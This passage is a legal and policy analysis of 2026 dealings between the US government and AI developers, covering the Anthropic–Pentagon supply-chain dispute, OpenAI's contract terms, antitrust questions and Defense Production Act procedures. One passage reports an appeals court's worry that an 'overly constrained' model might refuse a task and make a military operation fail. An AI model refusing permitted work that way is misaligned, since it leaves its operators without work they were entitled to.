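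OpenAI's case is less clear. Neither of the White House offices that made the request can stop a release by itself, just as the Rhode Island commission could not ban a book. But Lutnick had shown that he could, and Fable was still offline when he spoke to Altman, so he would not have needed to mention that power. "Companies will not screw with the White House," one person told Axios after the order against Anthropic.

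There is also evidence that OpenAI was willing. A source told Axios that the company had been working with the administration on the release since before Anthropic lost its models. OpenAI judged that GPT-5.6 was below its own "Critical" threshold for hacking ability, but it gave uncertainty about the model's abilities as a reason for a phased release. As in *Murthy*, the company had its own motives. No published account describes a threat from an official.

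On this evidence, a court would probably not find coercion, and it might never reach the question. A business that wanted GPT-5.6 in June would have to prove that OpenAI would have supplied it without the government's request. By mid-July the business could buy access, so it would have little left to complain about.

That does not make the decision voluntary in the everyday sense. A company is less free to refuse a request when it has reason to fear the consequences, and Kessler later made those fairly plain. When a congressman asked whether the government could compel the next developer to come forward, Kessler answered that companies now knew his bureau had "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models" if they did not follow the route in the executive order. S&P Global reported his answer in July, so it cannot have influenced OpenAI's decision in June, but it applies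 to every developer that has since had to decide whether to join the review.

### What if the companies want it?

The opposite worry is collusion, in which a company and officials agree on a restriction that suits them both and present it as the government's wish. A developer that wants to launch slowly to a few large customers, for example, might tell everyone else that the government asked it to. It might also hope that its own methods become the standard that rivals have to meet.

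The record supports some of this. Anthropic says it worked with the government for ten weeks on the approach behind the executive order. After the controls ended, it offered to help write a voluntary security standard for the industry and began drafting a common scale for jailbreak severity with Amazon, Microsoft and Google. Axios' *Trump admin blocks foreign access to Anthropic's most powerful AI* (2026) reports that Sacks kept licensing out of the executive order partly because he feared the biggest developers would capture the system.

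Companies may also use officials against each other. Amazon invests in Anthropic but also sells its own AI models, and its report led to the removal of a competing product. That does not show bad faith, and Cai and Haslett cite a person who said Amazon was responding to the administration's request for feedback.

By September Anthropic was on much better terms with the administration. Axios' *Lutnick* (2026) quotes the commerce secretary as saying of the company, "They've done what we asked. They're back on the right side," which suggests that it gave in to pressure. At a meeting of G20 ministers that week, Anthropic's co-founder Tom Brown praised a post by Trump in favour of data centres. Data centres have nothing to do with whether Fable's safeguards work, so Brown's praise suggests that the company was now courting favour. Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute, a policy group, had warned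 in June that companies would end up "competing for political favors" instead of customers.

Pressure and collusion can also follow one another. A developer might accept a restriction out of fear and later defend it because it keeps smaller rivals out. The table shows evidence that would help distinguish pressure from collusion.

| Evidence | Would suggest pressure | Would suggest collusion |
|---|---|---|
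| Launch plans from before the request | The company planned a wide release | The company already planned a limited one |
| Notes of calls and meetings | Officials mentioned penalties | The company proposed the limits or helped to word the request |
| Lists of customers | Officials rejected names the company wanted | Officials approved whatever the company sent |
| Treatment of rivals | Similar models faced the same limits | Rivals faced stricter limits than the company that helped to design them |
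| The company's later lobbying | It asked officials to end the limits | It asked officials to keep them or extend them to others |

The public evidence points more towards pressure in both cases. Anthropic lost the use of its best models for more than two weeks and protested publicly. OpenAI objected to making the process permanent, although a company that had arranged the limits itself might say the same. A small launch does not prove that officials forced it, because Anthropic had chosen to limit an earlier version of Mythos in April. Even if officials approved every name, that would not rule out pressure, because the company may have left out customers it expected them to reject.

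The government has some of the missing evidence. The messages about cleared partners that it withheld from Protect Democracy could show whether officials turned anyone down. They begin the day before OpenAI's launch and Lutnick's second letter to Anthropic. To learn whether anyone threatened OpenAI, outsiders would also need notes of Lutnick's conversation with Altman, if either side kept any.

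## Who sets the terms when developers work for military and intelligence agencies?

As a customer, the government can write its demands into a contract instead of an order. A developer can also ask for limits on how the government uses its product. In 2026 a disagreement over two such limits turned into a dispute about who decides how the United States uses AI for surveillance and war.

### Contracts outside the usual rules

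The Pentagon often buys new technology through an "other transaction agreement", which is exempt from most ordinary procurement rules. The name means that it is not a standard contract, grant or cooperative agreement. Congress first gave NASA the power to make these agreements in 1958 and later extended it to the Pentagon. Section 4022 of Title 10 of the US Code now covers prototypes, which can include a new military use for a commercial product such as a general-purpose chatbot.

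A statute authorises these deals, but Congress wrote it to attract companies that avoided defence work because of the paperwork, and didn't consider what the armed forces should be allowed to do with AI.

The Federal Acquisition Regulation, the government's main rulebook for buying things, does not apply to these agreements. The Pentagon must hold a competition where practicable, but it is exempt from the usual competition statute, which requires agencies to publish their reasons for choosing a supplier without competition. It can also leave out the standard clauses on prices, patents and accounting. The two sides can negotiate almost every term, including what the Pentagon may do with the product. If the Pentagon held a competition for the prototype and the prototype succeeds, the same company can get a much larger production deal without competing again.

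FOIA still applies, but a special provision protects a company's proposal, business plan and confidential technical information from release for five years. Agencies don't routinely publish the full text of ordinary contracts either, so the difference is smaller than it sounds.

Congress learns about only the largest deals in advance. Under the rules in force in July 2025, the Pentagon had to give the defence committees 30 days' notice of a prototype agreement expected to cost more than $500 million. For agreements between $100 million and $500 million, a senior procurement official had to give written approval, but nobody had to notify Congress. Congress's audit office can usually examine a company's records if payments under an agreement exceed $5 million, with an exception for companies that have not recently accepted government audits.

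### The July 2025 awards

On 14 July 2025 the Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office announced awards to Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI, each worth up to $200 million. Each award was well below the threshold for notifying Congress, although together they could total $800 million. Four rival companies would naturally have separate agreements, so the separate awards don't suggest that the Pentagon split up the work to avoid giving notice.

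The most detailed public notice was for OpenAI's award, which the Pentagon had already listed in June. The notice described the award as a prototype other transaction agreement for "warfighting and enterprise domains", with an expected completion date of July 2026 and initial funding of just under $2 million. The $200 million was therefore a ceiling, and the Pentagon could spend far less.

The Pentagon's announcements named the four companies and gave the maximum value and general purpose of the agreements. They did not include the agreements or mention any limits on use. Outsiders could not tell whether the companies had accepted the same conditions, or whether any had refused a condition.

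### Two things Anthropic would not allow

The public knows much more about Anthropic's terms because the company and the Pentagon fell out. Judge Rita Lin's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026) gives a detailed history based on emails and internal memos that the government had to produce.

Defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024. From March 2025 the Pentagon used Claude Gov, a version for national-security work, through other companies' platforms. Anthropic's usage policy for these customers was looser than its public one and allowed them to use Claude for foreign intelligence analysis and offensive hacking. But it always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, which roughly means letting a weapon choose and attack targets without a human decision.

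Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing these two limits, and it could not see the Pentagon's prompts. If an agency had broken the limits on a classified network, the company would probably never have found out.

In autumn 2025 the two sides discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil, a Pentagon AI platform. The Pentagon told Anthropic to remove all its restrictions and agree to "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of them but kept these two. On 9 January 2026 Hegseth instructed officials to put an "any lawful use" provision in every Pentagon contract for AI services.

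Anthropic gave a different reason for each limit. On weapons, it argued that Claude was not yet reliable enough, given how serious a mistake could be. That argument could weaken as models improve. On surveillance, it argued that AI makes things possible that existing law "was not written to address". An agency can already buy Americans' location records and other personal data from commercial brokers, often without a warrant. Officials would once have needed a huge staff to turn those records into a profile of every person in a city, but an AI system could do much of that work.

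The Pentagon mainly argued that a supplier should have no veto over military operations. Emil Michael, the under secretary who led the talks, said Anthropic's leaders had suggested in December that officials could call the company in real time to request an exception to one of its limits. Anthropic may have meant this as a concession, but a commander would understandably not want to make that call during an attack. Michael also complained that an Anthropic executive had questioned Claude's use in a military operation. Amodei told the Pentagon that the company had no objection to that use.

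### From a contract dispute to a blacklist

Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February. He called Claude's abilities "exquisite" and Anthropic's concerns "understandable", but gave the company until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept all lawful uses of Claude. If it refused, he would declare it a supply chain risk and cut it off from the government. He also raised the possibility of instead using the Defense Production Act to compel Anthropic to supply Claude without the limits, on the grounds that national security depended on it.

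Anthropic refused, and on the afternoon of the deadline Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its technology, with up to six months for agencies like the Pentagon to phase it out. About an hour later, Hegseth announced that no company doing business with the military could conduct "any commercial activity" with Anthropic. Taken literally, this would have barred military suppliers from using Claude even for work unrelated to their military contracts.

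The formal designation followed on 3 March. It rested partly on section 3252 of Title 10, which lets the defence secretary exclude a supplier from sensitive military computer systems if an "adversary" might sabotage or subvert them through its products. The section does not allow a government-wide ban or an order to contractors to cut all ties with the supplier. The secretary must also find that no less drastic measure would work, and must inform Congress. Hegseth wrote to the committees, but his letters did not describe which alternatives the Pentagon had considered.

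Michael had set out the case against Anthropic in a four-page memo. He warned that the company could disable or alter Claude during a war, and that the risk had grown as Anthropic became "increasingly hostile" in the press. Yet on 4 March, the day Anthropic received Hegseth's letter, Michael emailed Amodei about new contract wording and wrote, "I think we are very close here."

### Two courts, two answers

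Anthropic sued in two courts because Hegseth had relied on two laws. Lin heard the challenge to the section 3252 designation and to the wider bans. Challenges under the other law, the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018, go straight to the federal appeals court in Washington.

On 27 August Lin ruled for Anthropic on nearly everything. She held that the government had unlawfully retaliated against the company for its criticism, denied it a fair hearing before acting and exceeded its authority under section 3252. FedScoop's *Trump administration attempts to punish, ban Anthropic were unlawful, judge rules* (2026) notes that Anthropic lost its separation-of-powers claim and its claims against some agencies that had taken no action or only temporary steps.

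The appeals court reached nearly the opposite result on 25 September, upholding the designation under the 2018 law by two votes to one. The majority found that the Pentagon had "ample support" for treating Claude as a national-security risk (Stanciuc, 2026, *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic*).

| Question | Lin, 27 August | Appeals court majority, 25 September |
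|---|---|---|
| Which measures did the court review? | The section 3252 designation and the wider bans | The designation under the 2018 law |
| Did Anthropic meet the definition of a supply chain risk? | No | Yes |
| Why did the government act? | To punish Anthropic for its criticism | Because Anthropic refused an essential contract term |
| Did Anthropic get a fair chance to respond? | No | Yes |

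Part of the disagreement comes from the wording of the laws. Section 3252 refers to an "adversary", while the 2018 law covers the risk that "any person" may sabotage or "otherwise manipulate" a product. CCIA's *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) explains that the majority took "manipulate" to mean skilfully operating or controlling something, even without a bad motive, so Anthropic's reasons for its actions did not matter. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented, arguing that Congress had meant deliberate subversion by deceptive means.

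Henderson's reading seems better. "Manipulate" comes at the end of a list that includes sabotage and maliciously adding unwanted functions, but Anthropic stated its limits openly in a contract. On the majority's reading, a supplier can count as a security risk for insisting on a term that the Pentagon considers unreasonable. CCIA, a technology trade group that supported Anthropic in court, warns that this leaves other contractors unsure which terms they can safely defend.

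The judges also differed over how dangerous Claude was. The majority worried that an "overly constrained" model might shut down and cause an operation to fail (Reuters, *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic*, 2026). Lin found that Anthropic could not access, change or switch off a model once the Pentagon had it, and that the government had largely dropped its claim about secret access. These findings do not fully answer the majority's concern, because a model's training can lead it to refuse a task without any outside interference. But the Pentagon and its cloud providers test each new Claude model before using it. The government also conceded to Lin that Claude was no riskier than any other AI model whose inner workings it could not inspect.

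The ultimatum of 24 February supports the appeals court's view of the motive, since Hegseth tied the penalty to a contract term. But the scale of the penalty supports Lin's view, because the Pentagon could have protected its own systems by no longer using Claude in them, without forbidding contractors to use it for unrelated work or having the Treasury and the housing finance regulator drop it as well.

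Lin blocked those wider bans, and the September ruling concerned only the 2018 law. The Pentagon can therefore keep Claude out of its supply chain but cannot enforce the general boycott. Even a complete victory would not have restored Anthropic's contract. Outlook Business's *A US judge has blocked the Pentagon’s designation of Anthropic* reported in August that the Pentagon could still choose other suppliers and planned to finish removing Anthropic's products by 30 September.

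Both cases may continue. The government appealed against Lin's temporary order from March, according to the law firm Jones Walker, and the Justice Department did not immediately tell FedScoop whether it would appeal against the August ruling. In the other case, Anthropic asked the full appeals court on 13 October to rehear the matter, and the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* listed the case as ongoing in mid-November. The company argues that the ruling exposes American firms to punishment for refusing Pentagon demands, according to Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects the full court to take the case, because it has reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018.

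### What OpenAI agreed to

Within hours of the Pentagon's break with Anthropic, OpenAI announced a deal to put its models on the Pentagon's classified networks. OpenAI said it had much the same limits as Anthropic, which ruled out mass domestic surveillance and the use of its models to direct autonomous weapons. It said the deal also banned high-stakes automated decisions. This raised the question of why the Pentagon had accepted terms from OpenAI that it had refused Anthropic.

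The contract extracts that OpenAI published allow the Pentagon to use its models for "all lawful purposes". They prohibit the Pentagon from letting a model independently direct autonomous weapons where law, regulation or Pentagon policy requires human control. The main Pentagon policy, Directive 3000.09, calls for "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force" but does not ban autonomous weapons. This part of OpenAI's contract mostly restates limits that already applied to the government, whereas Anthropic's clause would have prohibited this use even when it was legal.

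The original surveillance clause similarly listed existing rules that the Pentagon would follow, including the Fourth Amendment. After strong criticism, OpenAI announced new wording in early March that bars intentional domestic surveillance of Americans, including through personal data bought from brokers. This made the clause considerably stronger, because such use of purchased data is often legal. OpenAI also said that intelligence agencies such as the NSA could not use its models under this contract without a further agreement.

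OpenAI says it has other protections too, because it runs the models in the cloud instead of handing them over, keeps its own safety systems in place and has staff with security clearances involved. These protections could matter more than the contract's wording, since Anthropic could not see what the Pentagon did with Claude. In an internal memo that leaked in March, Amodei called the "safety layer" in OpenAI's deal "safety theater", though he was not a neutral judge of a competitor's contract.

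OpenAI has not published the full agreement, so outsiders can't tell who decides whether surveillance was "intentional", what OpenAI's staff can see on a classified network, or what happens if the two sides disagree about the law. OpenAI says it can end the contract if the government breaks it. It also says the Pentagon must follow the surveillance and weapons rules as they stood at signing, even if those rules later change. The published wording partly supports this second claim because it cites a dated version of Directive 3000.09, but another clause could qualify that wording.

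### Who should decide?

For three months, Michael and Amodei exchanged emails and draft clauses on whether the armed forces could use AI for mass surveillance of Americans. Both men had a legitimate interest in the answer, but neither held elected office. In his January memo, Hegseth then set department-wide policy through contracts, without a vote in Congress. If Anthropic had accepted Michael's wording in March, the public might never have seen the emails or known exactly what the company had given up.

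The administration holds that the elected government should decide on every lawful use. Hegseth wrote that the president and the American people should control the armed forces, "not unelected tech executives". The appeals court majority took a similar view, leaving it to the president and the secretary to weigh the risks of a new technology. There are good reasons for this view. Voters can remove a president but not the head of Anthropic, and an army could hardly function if each supplier had its own list of permitted missions.

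But "lawful" is a weak limit where the law is old or doesn't cover the activity. In April 2024 the House voted 219 to 199 to stop agencies from buying data from brokers that they would otherwise need a warrant to get, but the Senate never passed the bill. A promise to follow surveillance law therefore leaves a large gap. Government lawyers also decide first what the law allows, sometimes in classified opinions that outsiders cannot challenge.

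Trump signed National Security Presidential Memorandum 11 on 5 June 2026. The Congressional Research Service reports that it requires national-security agencies to ensure that the AI systems they adopt are "reliable, robust, steerable, and controllable" and operate within applicable laws and policies. The reliability requirement reflects Anthropic's concern about weapons, while "controllable" could equally support the Pentagon's complaint about suppliers that keep their own limits. In practice, the agencies decide whether a system meets the standard.

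Anthropic held that a supplier may refuse to take part in particular uses. Amodei accepted that the Pentagon, not private companies, makes military decisions, and repeatedly offered to help it move to another supplier. Companies turn down customers all the time, and a developer may know better than a general where its model is likely to fail. Lin's ruling protects the freedom to refuse to a degree, since the Pentagon can change suppliers but can't punish the company for criticising it.

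A company's refusal matters less when the government can turn to other suppliers. Hegseth said he had many other vendors who had never raised such concerns. If so, Anthropic's refusal threatened no military operation, but it also did little to protect Americans from surveillance. If only one company could supply an adequate model, its refusal would stop the government, and the fear of a private veto would be much more reasonable. The public therefore can't rely on suppliers' refusals for protection, though forcing suppliers to act against their conscience would be worse.

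The remaining option is for Congress to write the rule. A statute would bind every agency and apply whichever company won the contract, and a new defence secretary could not cancel it. It would also settle what "all lawful uses" means, so a company could accept that phrase without depending on how government lawyers interpret old laws. Congress has already addressed one such question, declaring as a matter of policy in the defence act for 2025 that AI should not weaken the principle of human control over decisions to use nuclear weapons.

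Legislation is slow, and Congress might ban a system that would have made fewer mistakes than a frightened soldier. It might also approve the surveillance that Anthropic opposed, in which case a supplier could still object but could no longer argue that nobody had considered the question. For domestic surveillance, legislation is the most convincing of the three answers, because the people at risk are the voters and the basic rule can be public even when individual operations are secret. Legislating on weapons is harder, because a statute would have to define human control precisely enough to be useful without revealing how a system works.

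### Where classification clearly helps

Developers and security agencies could hardly do some of their joint work in public. For example, a developer may want to stop its model from helping someone build a nuclear weapon, but its staff mostly don't know which answers would be dangerous. Under the Atomic Energy Act, information about weapon design is secret from the moment anyone creates it, even outside the government.

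The National Nuclear Security Administration, which looks after America's nuclear weapons, began testing Claude for nuclear risks in 2024 and then worked with Anthropic on a classifier to detect dangerous conversations. Its experts drew up a list of warning signs that they could share with the company. Anthropic used the list to write several hundred artificial prompts, some about weapons and others about harmless subjects such as nuclear medicine and power stations. In August 2025 Anthropic reported that the classifier had caught about 95% of the weapons prompts without flagging any of the harmless ones.

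Those results come from invented prompts, and a determined person would probably write more devious ones. But the division between what was published and what was kept secret makes sense. Anthropic published the general method and the error rates, which other developers could learn from, while an attacker could have used a full list of warning signs to learn which words to avoid. The secrecy also did not hide a political choice, since hardly anyone thinks a chatbot should help people build nuclear weapons.

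The contract dispute still affected the National Nuclear Security Administration. After Trump's order in February, the agency told its teams to pause work that used Anthropic's models and issued stop-work orders to the company. It is unclear whether the orders covered the classifier.

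## Does the executive need a statute to make these arrangements?

A president doesn't need a statute to invite a company's chief executive to the White House, ask for a promise and announce the answer, because none of this changes anyone's legal rights. The White House Accord therefore didn't need one. Agencies can also make requests and agreements within the work Congress has given them. For example, CAISI's testing agreements fit fairly easily under laws that let government laboratories do research with companies.

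The executive can talk with AI developers without a statute, but it needs one to do more. It can't punish a company for refusing an arrangement unless a law provides the penalty. It can't spend money that Congress hasn't granted, and an agency generally needs legal authority even to accept gifts, since it could otherwise use donations to escape Congress's control of its budget. The Commerce Department has that authority, so it could probably accept the computing power that Anthropic offered in June. The executive also can't exempt companies from federal laws, including the ban on certain agreements between competitors.

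### Jackson's three categories

Courts often approach questions about presidential power through Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer. In April 1952, during the Korean War, a strike threatened to close America's steel mills. President Truman ordered his commerce secretary, Charles Sawyer, to seize most of them and keep them running. No statute authorized the seizure, and the Supreme Court ruled against Truman six to three.

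In *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Company v. Sawyer*, Justice Robert Jackson agreed with the result but wrote his own opinion, which later courts have relied on more than the majority's. He wrote that undefined presidential powers hold "both practical advantages and grave dangers". He sorted presidential actions into three categories, which the Robert H. Jackson Center's *Supreme Court Opinions October Term 1951* summarises. The president's power is greatest when Congress has authorised the action, expressly or by implication. If Congress has neither granted nor denied the power, the president acts in a "zone of twilight", where whether he has the power depends on events. His power is lowest when he goes against the will of Congress. Jackson put the steel seizure in this last category, because Congress had considered allowing such seizures in 1947 and decided not to.

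A pledge like the Accord probably doesn't need a statute, because the president takes nothing from a company that is free to refuse. The companies may not have been free, since the administration had forced one of them to take its best models offline three months before the signing. But a court would want evidence that officials used a threat to get the signatures, and nobody has published any.

The review framework falls in the zone of twilight because Congress has neither set up a government review of new models nor prohibited one. The administration can argue that Congress has given several departments the job of defending computer systems, and that asking developers for early access is a sensible way to do it. Protect Democracy argues in its lawsuit that officials have been deciding who may release advanced models, and who gets them first, "without any apparent statutory authorization".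 The choice of trusted partners is the part of the framework most open to legal challenge, since it affects organisations that never agreed to the procedure. The administration has the better argument as long as developers can safely stay out, but its argument weakens if officials use other powers against those that do.

Commerce Secretary Lutnick cited export-control law for the order that took Anthropic's models offline, so officials were claiming to act in the first category. If that law does not cover the remote use of a model, the order loses its statutory support. Anthropic could then have argued for the lowest category, since the House had passed a bill to extend export controls to remote access and the Senate had not. But a bill that has passed only one chamber is weaker evidence than Congress's 1947 decision, so the order would more likely fall in the zone of twilight. It would probably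 fail there too, because officials cannot threaten a company with criminal penalties that no statute provides.

### When agencies must ask the public first

The Administrative Procedure Act of 1946 requires agencies to publish many of their rules in draft and take public comments. The Supreme Court has held that the president is not an agency under the act, so Trump could sign the Accord without publishing a draft or taking comments. Agencies themselves do not have to take comments on general statements of policy, rules about their own procedures, or matters involving contracts or military or foreign affairs.

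Government departments wrote the review framework, so the Act could apply to it. A challenger could point out that courts look at how an agency uses a document as well as what the agency calls it. In 2000 the federal appeals court in Washington struck down a "guidance" document from the Environmental Protection Agency because the agency was treating it as binding. To help show that the framework is binding in practice, the challenger could cite Jeffrey Kessler's warning that his bureau had "tools" to use on developers that avoid the route in the executive order.

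The government would answer that a developer can ignore the framework without breaking any law. It could add that the National Security Agency, which is central to the review, belongs to the Pentagon, so the military exception applies. These are good answers, and a court would probably not require public comment.

The government has more trouble explaining why it hasn't published the finished framework. FOIA requires agencies to publish their general policies and procedures in the Federal Register, even if no one requests them. An agency that doesn't publish such a policy may not use it against anyone who had no actual notice of it. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had notice because officials showed them the draft, but a small developer or a rejected partner did not.

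FOIA's exemptions limit this duty too, so properly classified material can stay secret. But an outsider harmed by the framework would have a decent case if a judge rejected the exemptions the government has claimed for it.

### Are the companies an advisory committee?

Congress passed the Federal Advisory Committee Act in 1972, partly because it worried that business groups were shaping policy in private. The Act covers groups that the president or an agency sets up or uses to get advice, unless every member is a federal employee. Such a committee needs a charter and a balanced membership. It must announce its meetings, normally open them to the public, and keep minutes. It can close a meeting to discuss classified information or trade secrets.

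OpenAI, Anthropic and Google commented on the draft framework, which looks like the kind of private influence that worried Congress. If the Act applied, officials would have had to seek a wider range of members, perhaps including an open-model developer or a hospital.

But the courts have read the Act narrowly. In 1993 the appeals court in Washington held that the Act applies when people give advice as a group, but not when officials collect opinions from individuals. In 2005 the same court ruled for Vice President Dick Cheney in a dispute over his energy task force, because outsiders who attend an official committee's meetings do not become members unless they have a vote or a veto. The government can therefore say that it heard from three companies separately. Nobody outside the talks knows whether the companies sent back separate comments or agreed on a single set, which could decide the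 case.

The Act may be more likely to cover the regular meetings promised in the Accord. The six signatories are a fixed group that agreed with the president to set standards and best practices. If they write standards only for themselves, the Act doesn't apply because they aren't advising the government, but it probably does if the White House task force starts asking the group what federal policy should be.

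### What happened when officials governed by deal in 2008

In March 2008 the investment bank Bear Stearns ran short of cash. Its chief executive called a well-known lawyer, who alerted Timothy Geithner, then head of the Federal Reserve Bank of New York. As Skeel (2013) recounts, Bear Stearns then proposed a deal to JPMorgan Chase, and Geithner was heavily involved in what followed. JPMorgan bought Bear Stearns with the help of a large Federal Reserve loan.

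More deals followed that autumn. The legal scholars Steven Davidoff and David Zaring called the method "regulation by deal". Davidoff (2008) attributed the government's seemingly haphazard actions to the people in charge, many of whom were investment bankers used to negotiating a transaction, closing it and moving on to the next.

Officials also had practical reasons for choosing deals. A bank can collapse over a weekend, before Congress can pass a law or an agency can take comments. The law at the time gave regulators no orderly way to take over a failing investment bank, but it let the Federal Reserve lend in an emergency. With a loan and a willing buyer, officials could achieve much of what a takeover would have. In Davidoff and Zaring's account, officials pushed the limits of their legal authority and then asked Congress for a comprehensive law, which they used to make more deals.

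The first loss was consistency. The government helped Bear, let Lehman Brothers go bankrupt in September, and rescued the insurer AIG within two days, without publishing a rule to explain the differences. Congress then granted $700 billion, mainly believing that the Treasury would buy bad mortgage assets. Within weeks the Treasury was buying shares in banks instead. It called the programme voluntary, but officials had prepared talking points telling the heads of nine large banks that their regulators would require them to take the money whether or not they wanted it.

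The courts did little to check any of this. Zaring (2014) asks why they did not respond to the crisis when the other two branches of government did. In one case over AIG, the ruling was late and limited. In 2015 a federal judge decided that the government had broken the law by taking most of AIG's shares in return for its loan, but awarded the shareholders nothing. Two years later an appeals court threw out the claim because the shareholder who sued had no right to bring it.

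Scholars disagree about how much the law constrained officials during the financial crisis. In *Davidoff & Zaring on the government's response to the financial crisis*, Eric Posner shares Davidoff and Zaring's abstract and contrasts their view with his own and Adrian Vermeule's. Davidoff and Zaring see real legal limits on the deals, while Posner and Vermeule think officials exploited "black and gray holes", areas where the law sets no limits or only weak ones. Officials said they lacked the legal power to save Lehman, which gives Davidoff and Zaring's view some support.

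Officials handled Anthropic and OpenAI in June 2026 much as their predecessors had handled the banks, with urgent calls and terms tailored to each company. An emergency is a weaker excuse for the review framework, which officials took two months to write and intend to use on successive models. The bank rescues were also easier to follow afterwards, because listed companies had to disclose the main terms to their shareholders and Congress created a special inspector general to oversee the $700 billion. Deals with AI developers have no comparable inspector.

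### The lawsuit over slowing down

The executive cannot waive a statute, and this became a practical problem in September. On the 12th, Amodei published an essay urging AI companies to cooperate on slowing down to improve safety. Huamani (2026), in *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*, reports that Altman, Musk and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind publicly agreed the same day. Six days later, four paying chatbot subscribers sued the four companies, arguing that slower progress would make their subscriptions worth less.

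The plaintiffs' claim rests on section 1 of the Sherman Act of 1890, which prohibits agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. They want triple damages and a court order against the slowdown. *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* (Stan, 2026) reports that they don't allege the safety concerns are fake, and that they rely almost entirely on what the companies' leaders said in public. Amodei had written that the government would need to issue a "narrow waiver" for some safety conversations. Altman replied that OpenAI didn't need to wait for one. The plaintiffs use Amodei's statement as evidence that the companies knew about the legal risk, and Altman's as evidence that they went ahead anyway.

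They may struggle to prove an agreement, because several executives can praise the same idea without promising each other anything. Their best evidence may come from Chris Lehane, OpenAI's policy chief. Stan reports that he acknowledged that joint work with Anthropic and Google DeepMind had begun several weeks earlier, but the three companies could have been discussing safety tests rather than a slower pace.

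The legal risk also depends on the type of cooperation. Courts weigh the good and bad effects on competition of most agreements between competitors, but they treat price-fixing as illegal without weighing its effects. Sharing a test for biological weapons risks would probably be legal. Agreeing how fast to improve competing products is much riskier, and good intentions may not help. In a 1978 Supreme Court case, a professional society that stopped engineers from competing on price argued that cheap engineering was dangerous. The Court refused to accept public safety as a reason to suppress competition. On that view, companies can't decide for themselves that safety requires less competition, though Congress can.

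Companies may jointly ask the government for a rule, and Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026) reports that the plaintiffs don't object to such requests. A slowdown required by statute would be lawful even if companies could not lawfully agree to the same slowdown privately.

The president could not have given Amodei a complete waiver on his own. The Justice Department can write a business review letter, which tells companies that it does not currently intend to sue over a plan. The letter would be useful reassurance, but consumers and states could still bring their own cases. In 1940 the Supreme Court held that oil companies gained no immunity even if government employees had known of their scheme and "winked" at it. Trump's signature on the Accord therefore doesn't protect the six companies when they meet to set standards.

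The companies have since asked Congress and federal regulators for a broad antitrust exemption so they could coordinate a slowdown. The administration dismissed the request as "moat-digging", an attempt to keep rivals out (Law360, *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*). FTC chairman Andrew Ferguson had already questioned whether companies seeking such an exemption were sincere in asking for more regulation. Earlier in the year, senators had tried to add a narrower exemption to the annual defence bill (Gold 2026, *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill*).

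Most of the antitrust experts quoted in the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) opposed an exemption but welcomed guidance from the agencies. One warned that industries have a long history of setting anticompetitive standards "under color of safety justifications". In *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*, the lawyer Evan Miller argues that companies already have more room for joint safety work than the debate suggests.

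### A statute for voluntary agreements

In section 708 of the Defense Production Act of 1950, Congress set out a procedure for deals in which the government wants competitors to cooperate. The president must first find that conditions may pose a direct threat to the national defence or its preparedness programmes. An official confirmed by the Senate can then bring companies together, normally with the attorney general's approval and after consulting the FTC. The table compares the main steps, as set out in the U.S. Code's *War and National Defense* title, with what the White House did for the review framework. The administration did not have to follow section 708, because it was not offering anyone antitrust protection.

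| Step | Section 708 | Review framework |
|---|---|---|
| Ground rules | The agency publishes draft rules and takes public comments | No published rules |
| Drafting meetings | Seven days' public notice, with the Justice Department and the FTC present | Private talks with selected companies |
| Record of meetings | A word-for-word transcript | None published |
| Final text | Goes to Congress and is open to the public, with limited exemptions | Withheld |
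| Effect on competition | The attorney general publishes a finding that no less anticompetitive option would work, then monitors the agreement with the FTC | No published finding |
| Participants | Reasonably representative of the industry | Mainly the largest developers |
| Expiry | After five years, unless officials justify a renewal | No expiry date in the executive order |

Officials can close a section 708 meeting to protect classified information or trade secrets, and can remove them from the transcript. But the section allows only three of FOIA's exemptions, and Exemption 5, which covers internal deliberations, isn't one of them. The government relied partly on Exemption 5 to withhold the review framework. Section 708 also exempts these agreements from the Federal Advisory Committee Act, but replaces that law with its own detailed openness rules.

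In return, companies get a defence against lawsuits under federal or state antitrust law. It covers what they do to develop or carry out the agreement, as long as they follow its terms and the government actively supervises it. A company has to prove that it meets these conditions, and it loses the defence if the other side shows that the company acted in order to violate antitrust law. The Congressional Research Service's *The Role of Section 708 of the Defense Production Act* (2020) explains that the president could grant companies blanket immunity until Congress replaced that power with this narrower defence in 1975. The defence probably does not cover claims under state consumer protection laws.

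The procedure is fast enough to use. Trump ordered the Energy Department in May 2025 to seek agreements with nuclear fuel companies, and the department published its rules that August (eCFR's *Implementing Voluntary Agreements Under the Defense Production Act* (2025)). The Justice Department (2026) approved an updated version of the agreement in April 2026. The Pentagon has also turned to section 708 to increase weapons production. Breaking Defense's *Pentagon aims to sidestep collusion violations through Defense Production Act* (2026) quotes Michael Cadenazzi, an assistant defence secretary, as saying that section 708 let suppliers "essentially collude" without breaking antitrust law. His remark suggests that a published procedure can still produce a cosy deal.

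An agreement among AI developers to share information about dangerous hacking abilities would suit section 708 well. A general slowdown would fit less easily. Until 2009 the section was largely about expanding production, but Congress then broadened it to agreements that "help provide for the national defense", so the wording no longer clearly rules out an agreement to do less. The attorney general would still have to find that nothing less harmful to competition would work. That finding seems unlikely from an administration that has called the idea moat-digging. An agreement made now would not help with the September lawsuit, because the section's defence covers only agreements that the president initiates.

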